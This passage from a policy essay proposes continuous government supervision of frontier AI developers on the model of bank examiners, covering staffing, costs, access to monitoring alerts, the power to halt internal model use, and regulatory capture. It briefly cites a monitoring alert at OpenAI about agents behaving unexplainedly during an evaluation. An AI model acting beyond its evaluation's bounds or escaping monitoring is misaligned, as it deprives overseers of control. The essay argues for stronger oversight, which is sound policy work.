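Government examiners watch the largest American banks all year. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. These examiners read internal reports, some of which arrive daily, and meet regularly with everyone from directors to specialists. They can demand almost any document and question staff about how they reached a decision. They mostly check whether the bank's own risk management works, and investigate particular questions in depth when something looks wrong.

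Some bank examiners work inside the banks they supervise, but British supervisors generally work from their own offices. Supervisors' legal right to information and the time they spend getting to know one company matter more than where they sit. Federal inspectors at American nuclear power plants work on site because they need to see the machinery. A supervisor of AI developers could do most of the job remotely and visit a developer's offices to examine material too sensitive to leave the building.

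At Larch, supervisors might receive monitoring alerts and incident records every day, speak to Lind once a week, and repeat a hacking test if its result surprised them. They would need the power to delay a model's internal use as well as its release. With that power, a supervisor who read about the 27 June alert at OpenAI could have ordered the company to stop the evaluation until someone explained what the agents were doing. The supervisor might also have missed the alert's importance, as OpenAI's own responders did, but would have had less reason to want the evaluation to continue.

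Companies would find it harder to prepare for continuous supervision than for a fixed yearly list of questions. Continuous supervision also suits an industry in which a company can use a dangerous model for months before releasing it. Congress would have to give an agency the necessary powers, and the agency would need people who understood the models well enough to use those powers sensibly.

Supervising five developers with teams as large as those the Federal Reserve used would take 75 to 100 people. If each cost $500,000 a year, including support staff and equipment, the total would be $37.5 million to $50 million a year. The government could charge the developers for supervision, as it charges banks, and they could easily afford it, so recruiting staff would be harder than funding them. The cost would rise if many more companies reached the frontier, and an agency might then have to supervise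 only the largest this closely.

Supervisors still depend on the company to collect and organise most of what they read. A team of twenty supervisors can't read everything that thousands of employees and their models produce, and managers can discuss a problem in a corridor without leaving a record. An agency can reduce this dependence by choosing which records to sample and by talking to junior staff as well as executives.

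Supervisors who spend years with one company may come to share its view of what is safe. They talk to its staff every day, admire some of them, and may hope to work there for a much higher salary. This is a greater danger than with a yearly auditor because supervisors have more discretion about what to investigate and when to act. An agency could move them to another company every few years and make them wait before taking a job at a developer. New supervisors need time to learn how a company works, so the agency should avoid replacing a whole team at once.

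Supervisors can also find problems without getting them fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but hadn't done enough to make it correct them quickly. A supervisor of AI companies could set a deadline for fixing each serious problem it finds. For example, if Larch hadn't fixed a gap in its monitoring after 14 days, it would have to withdraw the affected models from internal use until it had.
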